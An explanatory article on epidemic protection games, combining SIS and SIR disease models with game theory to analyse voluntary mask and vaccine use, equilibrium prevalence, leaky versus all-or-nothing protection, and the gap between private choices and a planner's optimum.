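# Epidemic protection games: how people choose imperfect protection against disease, and how incentives change the outcome

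## What an epidemic protection game is

An epidemic protection game is a mathematical model of a population in which a disease is spreading and each person decides, out of self-interest, whether protection against it is worth the money, discomfort or inconvenience. The protection may be a mask, a bed net, a condom or a leaky vaccine, and it is usually imperfect, meaning that it lowers the chance of infection without removing it. The model uses mathematical epidemiology to describe how the disease spreads given what people do, and game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, to describe what people do given how much disease there is.

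Consider a person deciding whether to wear a mask for the coming week, an example that *Interplay of Strategic Decision Making and Spread of Epidemics* (Hota, 2025) also starts from. Suppose she has a 10 per cent chance of catching the disease without a mask, and a mask multiplies that risk by 0.45. She counts an infection as a loss of 80 and the discomfort of wearing the mask as a loss of 3, in the same units. Her expected loss from infection is 8 without the mask and 3.6 with it. The mask reduces that loss by 4.4, which outweighs the discomfort, so she wears it. If so many of her neighbours also wear masks that her risk halves, her own mask reduces the loss by only 2.2, and she stops wearing it. If enough people reason as she does, infections rise again and masks become worth wearing again.

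Her choice also affects other people, because she cannot pass on an infection she avoids. If she is already ill, a mask makes her less likely to infect them.

### The disease models

McAdams (2020), in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, traces the epidemiological half of these games to work by Ronald Ross and Hilda Hudson in 1916 and 1917, which Kermack and McKendrick made systematic in 1927. Modellers divide the population into people who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and, for some diseases, recovered and immune (R). A model's name lists the states a person passes through, in order. In an SIS model, recovery brings no immunity, so people become susceptible again straight away, as with gonorrhoea. In an SIR model, immunity lasts for life, which is roughly true of measles, while in an SIRS model it wanes and people become susceptible again.

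The transmission rate β combines how often people meet with how likely a meeting with an infected person is to pass on the disease. An infection lasts 1/γ on average, where γ is the recovery rate. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the number of people one case infects when everybody else is still susceptible. The disease spreads if R0 is above 1 and dies out otherwise.

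For the SIS model a single equation is enough. Write y for prevalence, the share of the population infected at a given time, and assume that people meet at random. Susceptible people make up a share 1 − y and each catches the disease at rate βy, while infected people recover at rate γ. So prevalence changes at the rate

dy/dt = βy(1 − y) − γy.

Prevalence is steady when the two terms cancel, which happens when y = 0 or when β(1 − y) = γ, so that y = 1 − γ/β. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 per day, an infection lasts five days, R0 is 2.5, and the second steady state is 1 − 0.4, or 60 per cent. At a prevalence of 10 per cent, 4.5 per cent of the population becomes infected each day and 2 per cent recovers, so prevalence rises. At 80 per cent, 8 per cent becomes infected each day and 16 per cent recovers, so prevalence falls. Prevalence therefore settles at 60 per cent whether it starts above or below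 that level. This is the endemic equilibrium, a steady state in which the disease persists at a constant positive prevalence. Each case then infects one other person, because only 40 per cent of the population is susceptible and 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

Immunity lowers endemic prevalence. If immunity wanes at rate ι, endemic prevalence becomes (1 − γ/β)/(1 + γ/ι), and an epidemic approaches that level in shrinking waves. With immunity that lasts ten days on average (ι = 0.1), it drops from 60 per cent to 20. The 2020 draft of McAdams's review has ι/γ in the denominator, which must be a slip, since the disease would then vanish when immunity is too brief to matter. When immunity is permanent and no new susceptible people arrive, there is no endemic equilibrium. Prevalence climbs until 60 per cent of the population has had the disease, the point known as herd immunity, and then declines. New infections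 continue during the decline, and with R0 at 2.5 about 89 per cent of people catch the disease before it disappears.

All these formulas treat β as a constant, but in a protection game it varies with people's choices. Philipson (1999), in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, pointed out that data could in principle distinguish the two cases. If behaviour is fixed, a susceptible person's daily risk always rises with prevalence, but if people protect themselves more as prevalence rises, the risk may level off or even fall. Philipson took the sharp drops in infection rates that often accompany outbreaks as support for the view that people respond to prevalence, but school closures, public campaigns or a change of season could produce the same drops.

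### Games in a large population

In a city of a million people, one person wearing a mask has no visible effect on prevalence. A population game assumes there are so many players that no single choice changes the totals at all, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and on the share of people choosing each action. This simplifies the mathematics considerably because, as Toxvaerd (2010) observes in *Recurrent Infection and Externalities in Prevention*, each person can take the course of the epidemic as given and need not consider how others will react to their choice.

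A Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. It doesn't require any agreement, and it may be bad for everyone. In a protection game, prevalence must also be steady. *Optimal Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics* (2024) defines a stationary Nash equilibrium as a state in which prevalence is at the endemic equilibrium that people's current choices produce, and nobody gains by switching at that prevalence. Often, some people protect themselves and others don't. If no one wore a mask, prevalence might be high enough to make masks worth wearing, and if everyone did, it might be too low. The population then settles at a prevalence in between, where wearing a mask and going without are equally good.

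In such an equilibrium, people do not take into account how their choices affect others. These ignored effects are called externalities. Suppose the earlier mask, which saved its wearer 4.4, costs 5 and also spares other people an expected loss of 2. She will not wear it, although the total benefit of 6.4 exceeds the cost. The review *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* describes free riding on vaccination in the same way, as a case where the cost is above the private benefit but below the private and external benefits together.

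The timing of this externality is easy to get wrong. At any given moment, Toxvaerd notes, a healthy person's risk depends on how many people are infected and not on how many other healthy people are protecting themselves, because healthy people transmit nothing. Their masks help her later, by way of lower prevalence. (Masks on infected people are different, and lower her risk at once.)

The delayed effect is enough to make protection a strategic substitute in the long run, meaning that other people's adoption weakens my own reason to adopt. More protection reduces disease, which makes protection less worthwhile. The first link holds quite generally. For example, *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption* (2025) proves that even with two competing strains, the endemic prevalence of each falls steadily as more people protect themselves.

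Choices can also be strategic complements, where other people's adoption strengthens my reason to adopt. The standard example is sexual abstinence, in a model by the economist Michael Kremer that Toxvaerd contrasts with his own. If 100 of 1,000 people looking for partners are infected, a partner picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being infected. If 500 of the uninfected people then stay at home, 100 of the remaining 500 are infected, so the chance rises to 20 per cent and the uninfected people who remain have more reason to leave. Such a game can have two equilibria, one in which everybody takes part and one in which only the infected do. Masks do not work this way, because a healthy person in a mask is still there for others to meet. Imperfect vaccines, however, may be complements, according to a result by Chen and Cottrell that Toxvaerd cites.

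### One decision or many

People can stop wearing a mask at any time, but they can't undo a vaccination, so the two decisions differ. In Toxvaerd's model of continuing protection, people look only at today's prevalence, since they can choose again tomorrow. Someone considering a vaccine that lasts for years has to consider how prevalent the disease will be over those years. The two problems have the same answer in the special case where nobody recovers from the disease. Prevalence then never falls, so protection that is worthwhile today stays worthwhile, and a person who takes it up might as well have been vaccinated. When people do recover, the two kinds of model give different results, and Toxvaerd warns against applying conclusions from one to the other. Some measures fall between continuing protection and permanent vaccination, such as vaccines that need boosters and the drugs that uninfected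 people take to lower their risk of HIV.

The best-known model of the one-off decision is by Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*. Parents decide whether to give a newborn child a vaccine that works perfectly and for life but carries some risk of harm. Let r be that risk as the parents perceive it, divided by the harm they expect if the child catches the disease, and let p be the share of children whose parents vaccinate. The disease follows an SIR model with births and deaths. In its steady state, an unvaccinated child catches the disease at some point with probability 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)), which shrinks as coverage grows. Parents are indifferent when this probability equals r, so the Nash equilibrium is

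p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r)),

or zero where the formula gives a negative number. Eradication requires coverage of 1 − 1/R0. With R0 at 2.5 that is 60 per cent, but if parents think the vaccine a tenth as risky as the disease, coverage stops at about 56 per cent. Any positive r leaves a gap. At the eradication threshold an unvaccinated child runs no risk from the disease, so even a tiny risk from the vaccine is enough to put the next parents off.

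Bauch and Earn also used the game to study vaccine scares. They found that a rise in perceived risk tends to reduce uptake more for pathogens with a high R0, such as measles and pertussis. The formula roughly shows why. With R0 at 15 and r at 0.1, equilibrium coverage is about 93 per cent. If parents come to believe that the vaccine is as dangerous as the disease, coverage drops to zero whatever R0 is, so the drop is much larger from 93 per cent than from 56. They also found that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even once perceived risk has fallen a long way.

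The history of vaccination loosely fits the pessimistic conclusion about eradication. Philipson, who had reached a similar conclusion for vaccines that people have to pay for, counted roughly forty vaccines on the market in 1999, of which only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its target. Free riding is one possible reason, but some pathogens also live in animals, and others change too quickly for a vaccine to keep up.

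### Where the models came from

Economists came to the subject through AIDS. HIV spreads mainly through sex, and people seemed likely to change their sexual behaviour as the danger grew. Posner and Philipson (1993), in *Private Choices and Public Health*, treated unprotected sex as a transaction between two partners who each weigh benefit against risk. Eskridge and Weimer (1994), in *The Economics Epidemic in an AIDS Perspective*, wrote the first partner's expected gain as B − C(1 − P1)P2, where B is the benefit, C the cost of infection, and P1 and P2 the probabilities that the first and second partner already have the virus. (The formula leaves out the chance of transmission in a single encounter.) The risk term is small when both partners are almost certainly healthy or both are almost certainly infected, so the theory predicts that these pairs will have unprotected sex.

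The book concluded that medical models had overpredicted the epidemic and that the case for government action was weak. Eskridge and Weimer accepted its general approach but not how it portrayed people. They argued that many people who caught HIV did not know the danger, had partners who deceived them, acted under duress or were adolescents. Their objection applies equally to later models that assume everyone knows the true risk.

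Two papers from 1996 added time and differences between people. *Rational Epidemics and Their Public Control* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1996) models a disease without recovery spreading among people who choose whether to protect themselves. They all go from no protection to protection when prevalence reaches a critical level. *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS* (Kremer, 1996) distinguishes people with few partners from people with many. Rising risk gives the first group a reason to cut back, while the second may become fatalistic and change little, or even take more partners. The pool of available partners then becomes more dangerous, and the same society may have more than one possible long-run level of infection. Early public health efforts could determine which level it reaches.

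According to McAdams, most economists then lost interest for two decades, and much of the best theory appeared in biology journals. The vaccination games date from this period. A year before the paper on childhood vaccines, Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) asked in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy* whether voluntary vaccination would give the United States enough immunity against a bioterrorist attack. Other researchers adapted the method to measures that people must keep using, such as mosquito repellent against dengue and bed nets against malaria, both mentioned in *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination*.

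The same mathematics also applies to computer security, because a machine that has been cleaned can catch the same virus again, as in an SIS model. In *Evolutionary Poisson Games for Controlling Large Population Behaviors* (2015), players choose whether to invest in protection without knowing exactly how many others there are, and the infection can spread only if enough players decline to invest.

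COVID-19 brought economists back to these games and drew in control engineers. Control theory studies systems that respond to their own state and how to steer them. A population that puts masks on and takes them off as prevalence changes is such a system. These researchers wanted to find the equilibrium, but also to know whether the population would reach it and how that depends on how fast behaviour changes relative to the disease. Hota and various co-authors published a series of such models from 2021 onwards. For example, *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics* (Satapathi and Hota, 2024) models people who have different numbers of contacts and decide whether to use a partially effective protection based on their number of contacts, whether they are infected, and the state of the epidemic as a whole.

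## Setting up the model and finding the equilibrium

The first step in building a protection game is to decide what happens to people after they recover. The SIS model, in which they become susceptible again, is the simplest choice because prevalence alone describes the state of the epidemic. It also has an endemic steady state, where the modeller can look for a stationary Nash equilibrium. For a single outbreak of an SIR disease, in which people become immune after recovery, the modeller has to track people's choices throughout the outbreak.

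With many diseases, a past infection changes the risk of reinfection but does not remove it. In *Coupled Evolutionary Behavioral and Disease Dynamics under Reinfection Risk*, Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues (2022) find all the equilibria of the SIS game, then extend it to such diseases with an SIRI model (susceptible, infected, recovered, infected again). Recovered people in this model catch the disease at a lower rate than before if infection leaves some immunity, or at a higher rate if it has weakened them. The SIRI model is much harder to analyse, and they do so only for populations whose behaviour adjusts much faster than the disease spreads.

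### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

The modeller must next choose how protection fails. A vaccine that is 80 per cent effective could cut every recipient's risk by 80 per cent at each exposure, or it could protect 80 per cent of recipients completely and the rest not at all. Epidemiologists call the first kind leaky and the second all-or-nothing. Real vaccines may combine the two. In *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics*, Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually can't tell how a vaccine combines them, because they would have to follow people for a long time through repeated, known exposures.

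Leaky and all-or-nothing protection differ only after the first exposure. Suppose that each exposure infects an unprotected person with probability 10 per cent, and that protection leaves 45 per cent of this risk. On average, a user then has a 4.5 per cent chance of infection at the first exposure with either kind of protection. Someone with leaky protection faces the same 4.5 per cent risk at every exposure, and has a 60 per cent chance of having caught the disease after twenty. With all-or-nothing protection the chance is only 40 per cent, because 55 per cent of users can never catch the disease. *Epidemic modelling* (2008) gives the same reason for the general result that a major outbreak infects more people under a leaky vaccine than under an all-or-nothing vaccine of equal efficacy.

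Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5, which would infect 90 per cent of the population if nobody had a vaccine. They then gave half the population a vaccine of 60 per cent efficacy before the epidemic began. If the vaccine was leaky, 63 per cent of people still caught the disease, against 50 per cent if it was all-or-nothing. The gap was largest when R0 was high, efficacy was around 50 per cent, and many people received the vaccine early. The coverage that prevents an epidemic altogether is the same for both kinds, (1 − 1/R0)/e, where e is the efficacy. When a disease is still rare, hardly anyone meets it twice, so only the first exposure matters. (In this example the formula gives 100 per cent, so vaccinating half the population could slow the epidemic but not prevent it.)

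Leaky and all-or-nothing protection also lead to different prevalence when a disease is endemic. *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model* notes that an all-or-nothing vaccine that works for a share k of its users has the same effect as a perfect vaccine with k times the coverage. Suppose everyone uses a measure that removes 55 per cent of the risk of catching an SIS disease with transmission rate β = 0.5 and recovery rate γ = 0.2. If the measure is leaky, the transmission rate falls to 0.225 and prevalence settles at 1 − 0.2/0.225, or 11.1 per cent. If it is all-or-nothing, the disease circulates only among the 45 per cent for whom the measure does not work, and prevalence settles at 0.45 − 0.2/0.5, or 5 per cent.

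Leaky protection is usually the better assumption for masks and bed nets. A mask that fits well on some days and badly on others gives its wearer an average level of protection over time. All-or-nothing protection makes sense when protection consistently fails for the same people, such as those whose immune systems do not respond to a vaccine.

The assumption can also change the advice drawn from a model. If a vaccine protects completely, it often makes sense to give it first to the people with the most contacts. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky protection reveals three patterns in the relative advantages of vaccination strategies*, simulated a leaky vaccine in a community of 2,279 residents, with enough doses for half of them. Giving the doses to the most exposed people usually lowered the peak of the epidemic. But with an R0 of 3 and an initial efficacy of 80 per cent, it prevented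 1.6 percentage points fewer infections overall than giving out the doses at random. Xing and colleagues suggest that highly exposed people encounter the disease so often that many catch it despite the vaccine.

### Protecting the wearer and protecting others

Protection can guard the person who uses it, the people around them, or both, so the model represents the two effects separately. The relative susceptibility α multiplies a healthy user's risk of infection. Source control lowers the rate at which an infected user transmits the disease from βU to βP.

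Pejó and Biczók (2021), in *Games in the Time of COVID-19*, separate the two effects completely. In their game, a cheap "out" mask protects only other people, and an expensive "in" mask, with a valve that lets breath out unfiltered, protects only its wearer. When two people who know each other's infection status meet and exactly one is infected, the healthy one wears the expensive mask and the infected one wears no mask. The pair would be better off overall if the infected person wore the cheap mask, but nobody in this game ever chooses it, because the wearer would pay for it and only the other person would benefit.

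A game with source control therefore has to give infected people some reason to protect themselves, or the difference between βU and βP has no effect. Hota, Satapathi and Maitra (2023), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics with Asymptomatic Infection*, use a penalty CU for infected people who go unprotected. It is an expected penalty, so a fine of 220 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught gives a CU of 22. They add that infected people may want to protect their families. An earlier conference paper on the SIS game, *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics* (Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues, 2022), mentions that the illness may also get worse in people who behave carelessly. The algebra is the same for all these motives, but a modeller should say which one CU stands for, because a government can raise a fine but has little influence over how much people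 care about their families.

Other models do not separate the two effects. In *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning* (Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin, 2026), a share x of the population follows distancing rules, whether infected or not, and the transmission rate becomes β(1 − x). The payoffs come from a matrix that lists what rule-followers and rule-breakers get when they meet, with entries that change as prevalence rises. This is enough for the paper's purpose, which is to compare how people learn. But the model assumes that transmission stops completely if everyone distances, and with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the disease would disappear once 60 per cent complied. The matrix also has no separate entries for the price of a mask and how well it works, so the model would be awkward for designing a subsidy.

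### What people know and what they pay

Satapathi and colleagues assume that people know whether they are infected and how prevalent the disease is. The first assumption is reasonable for an illness with obvious symptoms but poor for COVID-19, since many infected people feel well and can act only on the probability that they are infected. Hota and colleagues argue that people could learn the prevalence during the pandemic from the published results of daily tests. This is a little optimistic, since people who sought a test were probably more likely than others to be ill.

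The agents are also myopic, so they compare today's cost of protection with today's risk of infection. The infection loss L is per infection, while the protection cost CP is per day, because someone who wears a mask bears the same cost again each day. In *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs* (2025), by contrast, people bear the cost of a vaccine once, before they face the disease.

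L may include medical bills, lost wages and the unpleasantness of being ill. Satapathi and colleagues note that L can also reflect how severe people think the disease is, and they treat it as a known constant.

### The payoffs and the prevalence equation

Let zS be the share of susceptible people who go unprotected, and zI the share of infected people who do. If everybody mixes at random, an unprotected susceptible person catches the disease at the rate

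(βU zI + βP(1 − zI))y

per day. The expression in brackets is the average infectiousness of infected people, which can be written b for short. Protection multiplies the risk by α. The four payoffs, all of them losses, are then:

- susceptible and unprotected: −Lby
- susceptible and protected: −CP − αLby
- infected and unprotected: −CU
- infected and protected: −CP

The infection-risk term does not apply to infected people because they already have the disease. Satapathi and colleagues allow the cost of protection to differ between infected and healthy people, but Hota and colleagues use the same cost, CP, for both, so there is one fewer parameter to estimate.

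The SIS equation stays as it was, except that β is now a product of two averages:

dy/dt = [(1 − y)(zS + α(1 − zS))b − γ]y.

The term zS + α(1 − zS) is the average susceptibility of healthy people. It equals 1 if none of them protect themselves and α if all of them do.

Hota and colleagues illustrate the game with α = 0.45, βP = 0.5, βU = 0.65, γ = 0.2, L = 80 and CU = 22, and vary the protection cost. With these values the transmission rate is 0.65 if nobody uses protection and 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 if everybody does, a reduction of about two thirds.

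### Solving the game

Infected people compare only CP with CU, so if CP is below CU, they all protect themselves. Then zI is zero, b equals βP, and βU drops out of the problem.

A susceptible person now has a daily infection risk of βPy without protection. Protection removes a share 1 − α of that risk, which is worth L(1 − α)βPy to her, and it costs CP. The two are equal at the prevalence

y* = CP/(L(1 − α)βP),

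which is called the indifference prevalence. Above it she protects herself, and below it she doesn't. With the values above, L(1 − α)βP is 80 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 22, so y* is simply CP/22. (CU is also 22, but that is a coincidence.)

This describes what people do at a given prevalence. The disease equation gives the prevalence that results from what they do. For a given zS, the endemic equilibrium is

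y = 1 − γ/(βP(zS + α(1 − zS))).

It rises with zS, from 1 − γ/(αβP) = 0.111 when all susceptible people protect themselves to 1 − γ/βP = 0.6 when none do. An equilibrium of the game must satisfy both conditions, which can happen in three ways.

If everyone protects themselves, prevalence is 0.111. Nobody wants to stop if prevalence is at least y*, so CP can be at most 22 × 0.111 = 2.44. If no susceptible person uses protection, prevalence is 0.6. Nobody wants to start if prevalence is at most y*, so CP must be at least 22 × 0.6 = 13.2.

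For costs between 2.44 and 13.2, neither of these outcomes can last, so some susceptible people must protect themselves while others don't. Since they are all alike, this is an equilibrium only if both actions are equally good, so prevalence must equal y*. Putting y* into the disease equation and solving for zS gives the share who go unprotected:

zS = [γ/(βP(1 − y*)) − α]/(1 − α).

This share lies between 0 and 1 exactly when y* lies between 0.111 and 0.6, so the three cases have no gaps or overlaps. Each cost has only one equilibrium because a larger unprotected share means more disease, which strengthens the reason to use protection. Satapathi and colleagues also show that each equilibrium is stable in the range of costs where it applies.

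When CP = 5, the indifference prevalence is 5/22, or 0.227, and the formula gives zS = (0.2/0.386 − 0.45)/0.55 = 0.123, so about 12 per cent of susceptible people go unprotected. Nobody gains by switching, because the expected loss is the same either way. An unprotected person has a daily infection risk of 0.5 × 0.227 = 11.4 per cent and an expected loss of 9.09. Protection reduces the expected loss from infection to 4.09, but adding its cost of 5 brings the total back to 9.09. Prevalence is steady because 4.5 per cent of the population catches the disease each day and 4.5 per cent recovers, which means the average person falls ill every 22 days. These illustrative values do not describe a real disease.

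| Protection cost CP | Prevalence | Share of susceptible people unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 2% |
| 5 | 22.7% | 12% |
| 8 | 36.4% | 32% |
| 12 | 54.5% | 78% |
| 15 | 60.0% | 100% |

Prevalence doubles as the cost of protection rises from 2.44 to 5, although 88 per cent of susceptible people still use protection at the higher cost. This happens because the disease barely survives when everyone uses protection. Each case would then infect only 0.225/0.2 = 1.125 people in a fully susceptible population, so even a few unprotected people can raise prevalence substantially.

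### When the assumptions change

The case where everyone uses protection exists only if γ is below αβP. In the example, γ is 0.2, just below αβP at 0.225. With better masks (α under 0.4), universal use would eliminate the disease. But then universal use could not be an equilibrium at any positive cost, as in Bauch and Earn's vaccination game, and the disease would persist. Perfect protection (α = 0) is an extreme example. If γ is above βP, the disease dies out even when no healthy person uses protection, provided infected people do.

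If CP rises above CU, infected people stop protecting themselves and βU replaces βP in all the formulas. In the example this happens at a cost of 22. No healthy person uses protection at that cost, so only infected people change their behaviour, and prevalence jumps from 0.6 to 1 − 0.2/0.65 = 0.692. Satapathi and colleagues point out that the same method works if a fixed share of infected people always goes unprotected, with the average infectiousness b in place of βP.

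The choice of disease model can matter as much as any of these numbers. Suppose that one infection halves the risk of later ones, as it might in the SIRI model. In the long run everybody has had the disease, so the reinfection rate of 0.25 replaces βP. At CP = 5 nobody finds protection worthwhile, and prevalence is 1 − 0.2/0.25, or 20 per cent. This is close to the 22.7 per cent of the SIS game, even though most susceptible people wear masks in that game and none of the recovered people do here.

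### Why the recovery rate drops out

When some susceptible people protect themselves and others don't, prevalence is CP/(L(1 − α)βP), which does not contain the recovery rate γ. This seems odd at first, because one would expect faster recovery to make a disease less common.

Suppose a new treatment shortens the illness from 5 days to 3.3, so that γ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, while CP stays at 5. Prevalence falls at first, but then a mask is no longer worth its cost, so some people stop wearing one. Infections rise again until prevalence is back at 22.7 per cent, the only level at which people are indifferent between wearing a mask and not. By then the unprotected share of susceptible people has grown from 12 to 59 per cent. The recovery rate thus changes how many people wear masks but not equilibrium prevalence, which depends on costs and risks. New infections increase from 4.5 to 6.8 per cent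 of the population per day, because shorter illnesses must be more frequent to keep the same number of people ill at any one time.

The calculation holds L at 80. If the loss from an infection consists mainly of days spent ill, a shorter illness should also reduce L. If L falls to two thirds of its old value, the indifference prevalence rises to 34 per cent. The treatment would then make the disease more common, though each case would do less harm.

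Prevalence at the stable equilibrium falls as the recovery rate γ rises if everyone uses protection or if no susceptible person does. Satapathi and colleagues remark that it falls without making an exception for the case in between, but their own formula gives a constant prevalence when only some susceptible people use protection. With the values in their diagram of how the equilibrium depends on γ (CP = 1, α = 0.5, βP = 0.15 and L = 80), prevalence is 16.7 per cent for every recovery rate between 0.0625 and 0.125. In the example with CP = 5, it is 22.7 per cent for every rate between 0.174 and 0.386. At higher rates, no susceptible person uses protection, and faster recovery does reduce prevalence.

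Unlike γ, the transmission rate βP appears in the formula, because it determines how dangerous a given prevalence is to a healthy person. The price of protection, CP, has the most direct effect on prevalence. Halving it from 5 to 2.5 halves prevalence to 11.4 per cent, but lowering it further has almost no effect, because nearly everyone already uses protection.

### Common errors in the set-up

Many errors come from copying a formula whose symbols mean something different. In *Incorporating vaccine effects into epidemiological models* (Middleton, Eales and colleagues, 2026), a guide to common pitfalls, α is the share of the risk that a vaccine removes, whereas in the SIS games it is the share that remains. In *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption*, zS is the share of susceptible people who do use protection. Satapathi and colleagues also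 label the three endemic equilibria E2, E3 and E4, while Hota and colleagues label them E1, E2 and E3.

The following table shows how some typical errors change the result for the example with CP = 5. The correct prevalence is 0.227, with 12 per cent of susceptible people unprotected.

| Error | Result | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Entering α as the share of risk removed (0.55) | Prevalence 0.278, 1% unprotected | Set α to 1. Protection is then useless and nobody should pay for it. |
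| Putting zS into the disease equation as the protected share | Prevalence settles at 0.571, not at the indifference level | Raise the unprotected share. Prevalence should rise. |
| Using βU in the payoffs although infected people protect themselves | Prevalence 0.175, 6% unprotected | Compare the risk in the payoffs with the rate at which unprotected people catch the disease in a simulation. |
| Entering CP per week (35) and everything else per day | Nobody protects, prevalence 0.692 | Convert all rates and running costs to weeks. Prevalence should not change. |

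A one-off cost causes a similar problem with units. Protection is worth only 13.2 per day even at a prevalence of 60 per cent, so a modeller who compares the full price of a vaccine, say 50, with one day's risk will conclude that nobody would ever take it.

The formula for the mixed equilibrium gives impossible results if the cost CP is outside its range, which here runs from 2.44 to 13.2. At CP = 15, it gives a prevalence of 68 per cent, which is more than the disease can reach when infected people wear masks, and an unprotected share of 147 per cent among susceptible people. At CP = 1.5, the unprotected share is negative. It is safest to compute the two thresholds before choosing a formula.

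Confusing leaky with all-or-nothing protection is harder to notice, because both give the same risk at the first exposure. To tell them apart, the modeller can simulate repeatedly exposing a group of protected people and count how many have ever caught the disease. The count eventually reaches the whole group if protection is leaky, but levels off below that if it is all-or-nothing. Vaccine trials usually calculate efficacy by comparing the total shares of vaccinated and unvaccinated people infected. Middleton and colleagues show that for a leaky vaccine, this figure understates the reduction in risk per exposure. A modeller who uses it as the per-exposure reduction and then simulates the same trial will get back a lower efficacy than the one she put in.

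Simulations can also get stuck in states that are not Nash equilibria. Satapathi and colleagues assume that people imitate others who are doing better, and nobody can imitate an action that no one is taking. If every susceptible person starts unprotected, they all stay unprotected, even at a prevalence of 60 per cent, where a mask that costs 5 is worth 13.2. For the same reason, a population in which everybody wears a mask and nobody is infected never changes, although each person would be better off without the mask. Starting with a few infections and at least a small share of people taking each action avoids the problem.

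Anyone who checks their code against the plots of Hota and colleagues will find an unprotected share of 0.154 at CP = 5, not 0.123. Both numbers are right, because in that plot a fifth of healthy people receive a false warning that they are infected, and all of them wear masks. The unprotected share is 0.154 among the other four fifths, and 0.8 × 0.154 = 0.123 among all healthy people.

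## Comparing private choices with the best collective outcome

Economists measure how far an equilibrium falls short of the best result for the population by comparing it with the choice of a planner, an authority that decides for everyone and counts everyone's costs. The planner faces the same disease and has the same masks available at the same price.

The externality in a susceptible person's choice consists of all the infections she would cause in others, directly or indirectly, if she fell ill, and the planner counts all of them.

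### The planner's choice in the running example

Suppose that the planner wants the lowest average cost per person per day in the steady state, and that infected people always protect themselves. In a steady state a share γy of the population falls ill each day, so infections cost Lγy per person per day. All infected people and a share 1 − zS of susceptible people pay for protection, so the average cost is

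Lγy + CP[y + (1 − y)(1 − zS)].

When CP = 5, equilibrium prevalence is 22.7 per cent and infections cost 80 × 0.2 × 0.227 = 3.64 per person per day. About 90 per cent of the population uses protection, which adds 4.52, for a total of 8.16. If everyone used protection, prevalence would be 11.1 per cent. Infections would cost 1.78 and protection would cost 5, for a total of 6.78, which is 1.38 or about 17 per cent lower.

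| Protection cost CP | Average cost with voluntary choices | Average cost if everyone uses protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 4.78 |
| 5 | 8.16 | 6.78 |
| 8 | 12.17 | 9.78 |
| 12 | 16.46 | 13.78 |
| 15 | 18.60 | 16.78 |
| 20 | 21.60 | 21.78 |

These figures are calculated from the equilibrium formulas of Satapathi and colleagues and the illustrative parameter values, not measured. When protection costs 15 (CP = 15), no susceptible person uses it voluntarily, and prevalence is 60 per cent. Infections then cost 9.6 and infected people's masks cost 9, for a total of 18.6. Universal protection would cost less, at 16.78.

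This planner never wants only some susceptible people to use protection. To lower steady-state prevalence by one percentage point, another α/(1 − α) = 0.82 per cent of the population has to use it, whatever the current prevalence. Each additional user therefore saves the population the same amount, Lγ(1 − α)/α, or about 19.6 per day. If protection costs less than that, the planner wants everyone to use it, and if it costs more, no susceptible person. (The formula assumes that the disease persists even under universal protection, as it does here.)

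The private benefit of protection is 22y per day, which is only 5 at a prevalence of 22.7 per cent. Most of the benefit goes to other people. People in this game look only at today's risk, but their short-sightedness doesn't explain the gap. Someone who minimised her own long-run average cost at this prevalence would value protection even less, at about 4 per day, because if she avoids an infection today, she can still catch the disease tomorrow.

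### Whether infected people must protect themselves

At high protection costs, the result depends heavily on the assumption that infected people always use protection. If the penalty CU is a fine, the planner could abolish it. If nobody used protection, prevalence would be 69.2 per cent and the average cost would be 11.1, all of it from infections. At CP = 15, that is far below the average cost of 16.8 when everyone uses protection. A planner who could abolish the fine would want everyone to use protection if it cost less than about 9.3, and nobody to use it if it cost more.

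Susceptible people would not accept this at CP = 15. If the infected alone went without masks, enough susceptible people would buy them to bring the average cost to 13.0. They would protect themselves too much because they count each infection avoided today as a full gain, even though many of them will soon catch the disease anyway.

If CU instead represents a real harm, such as a more serious illness, it cannot be abolished like a fine. Going unprotected would then cost infected people 22 per day, and the average cost if nobody wore a mask would be 26.3. At CP = 5, universal protection is best whether CU is a fine or a real harm.

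### When people plan ahead

Toxvaerd asks whether fully rational people who plan for the indefinite future would still protect themselves too little. In his SIS model, protection works perfectly for as long as someone uses it. Susceptible people can choose any level of exposure at each moment, while infected people have no decision to make. Per unit of time, complete protection costs c and being ill costs h. People discount the future at rate ρ, and the planner minimises the sum of everyone's costs, discounted at the same rate.

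Individuals and the planner follow the same kind of rule. Above a critical prevalence they choose complete protection, and below it none. At the critical level they choose just enough protection to keep prevalence there, so this is also the steady state. The critical levels are

- for the planner: ρc/(β(h − c))
- for individuals: (ρ + γ)c/(β(h − c)).

In one example, a disease lasts a year on average (γ = 1 per year), its transmission rate is 2 per year, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and protection costs a fifth as much as being ill. Without protection, prevalence would be 50 per cent. Individuals acting for themselves reduce it to 13.1 per cent, and the planner reduces it to 0.6 per cent.

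The two formulas differ because the planner assigns a larger loss to each infection. For an individual, who recovers at rate γ, the loss from becoming infected is (h − c)/(ρ + γ). For the planner it is (h − c)/ρ, as if the illness lasted forever, because in a steady state each infected person infects one other on average before recovering, so the chain of infection continues.

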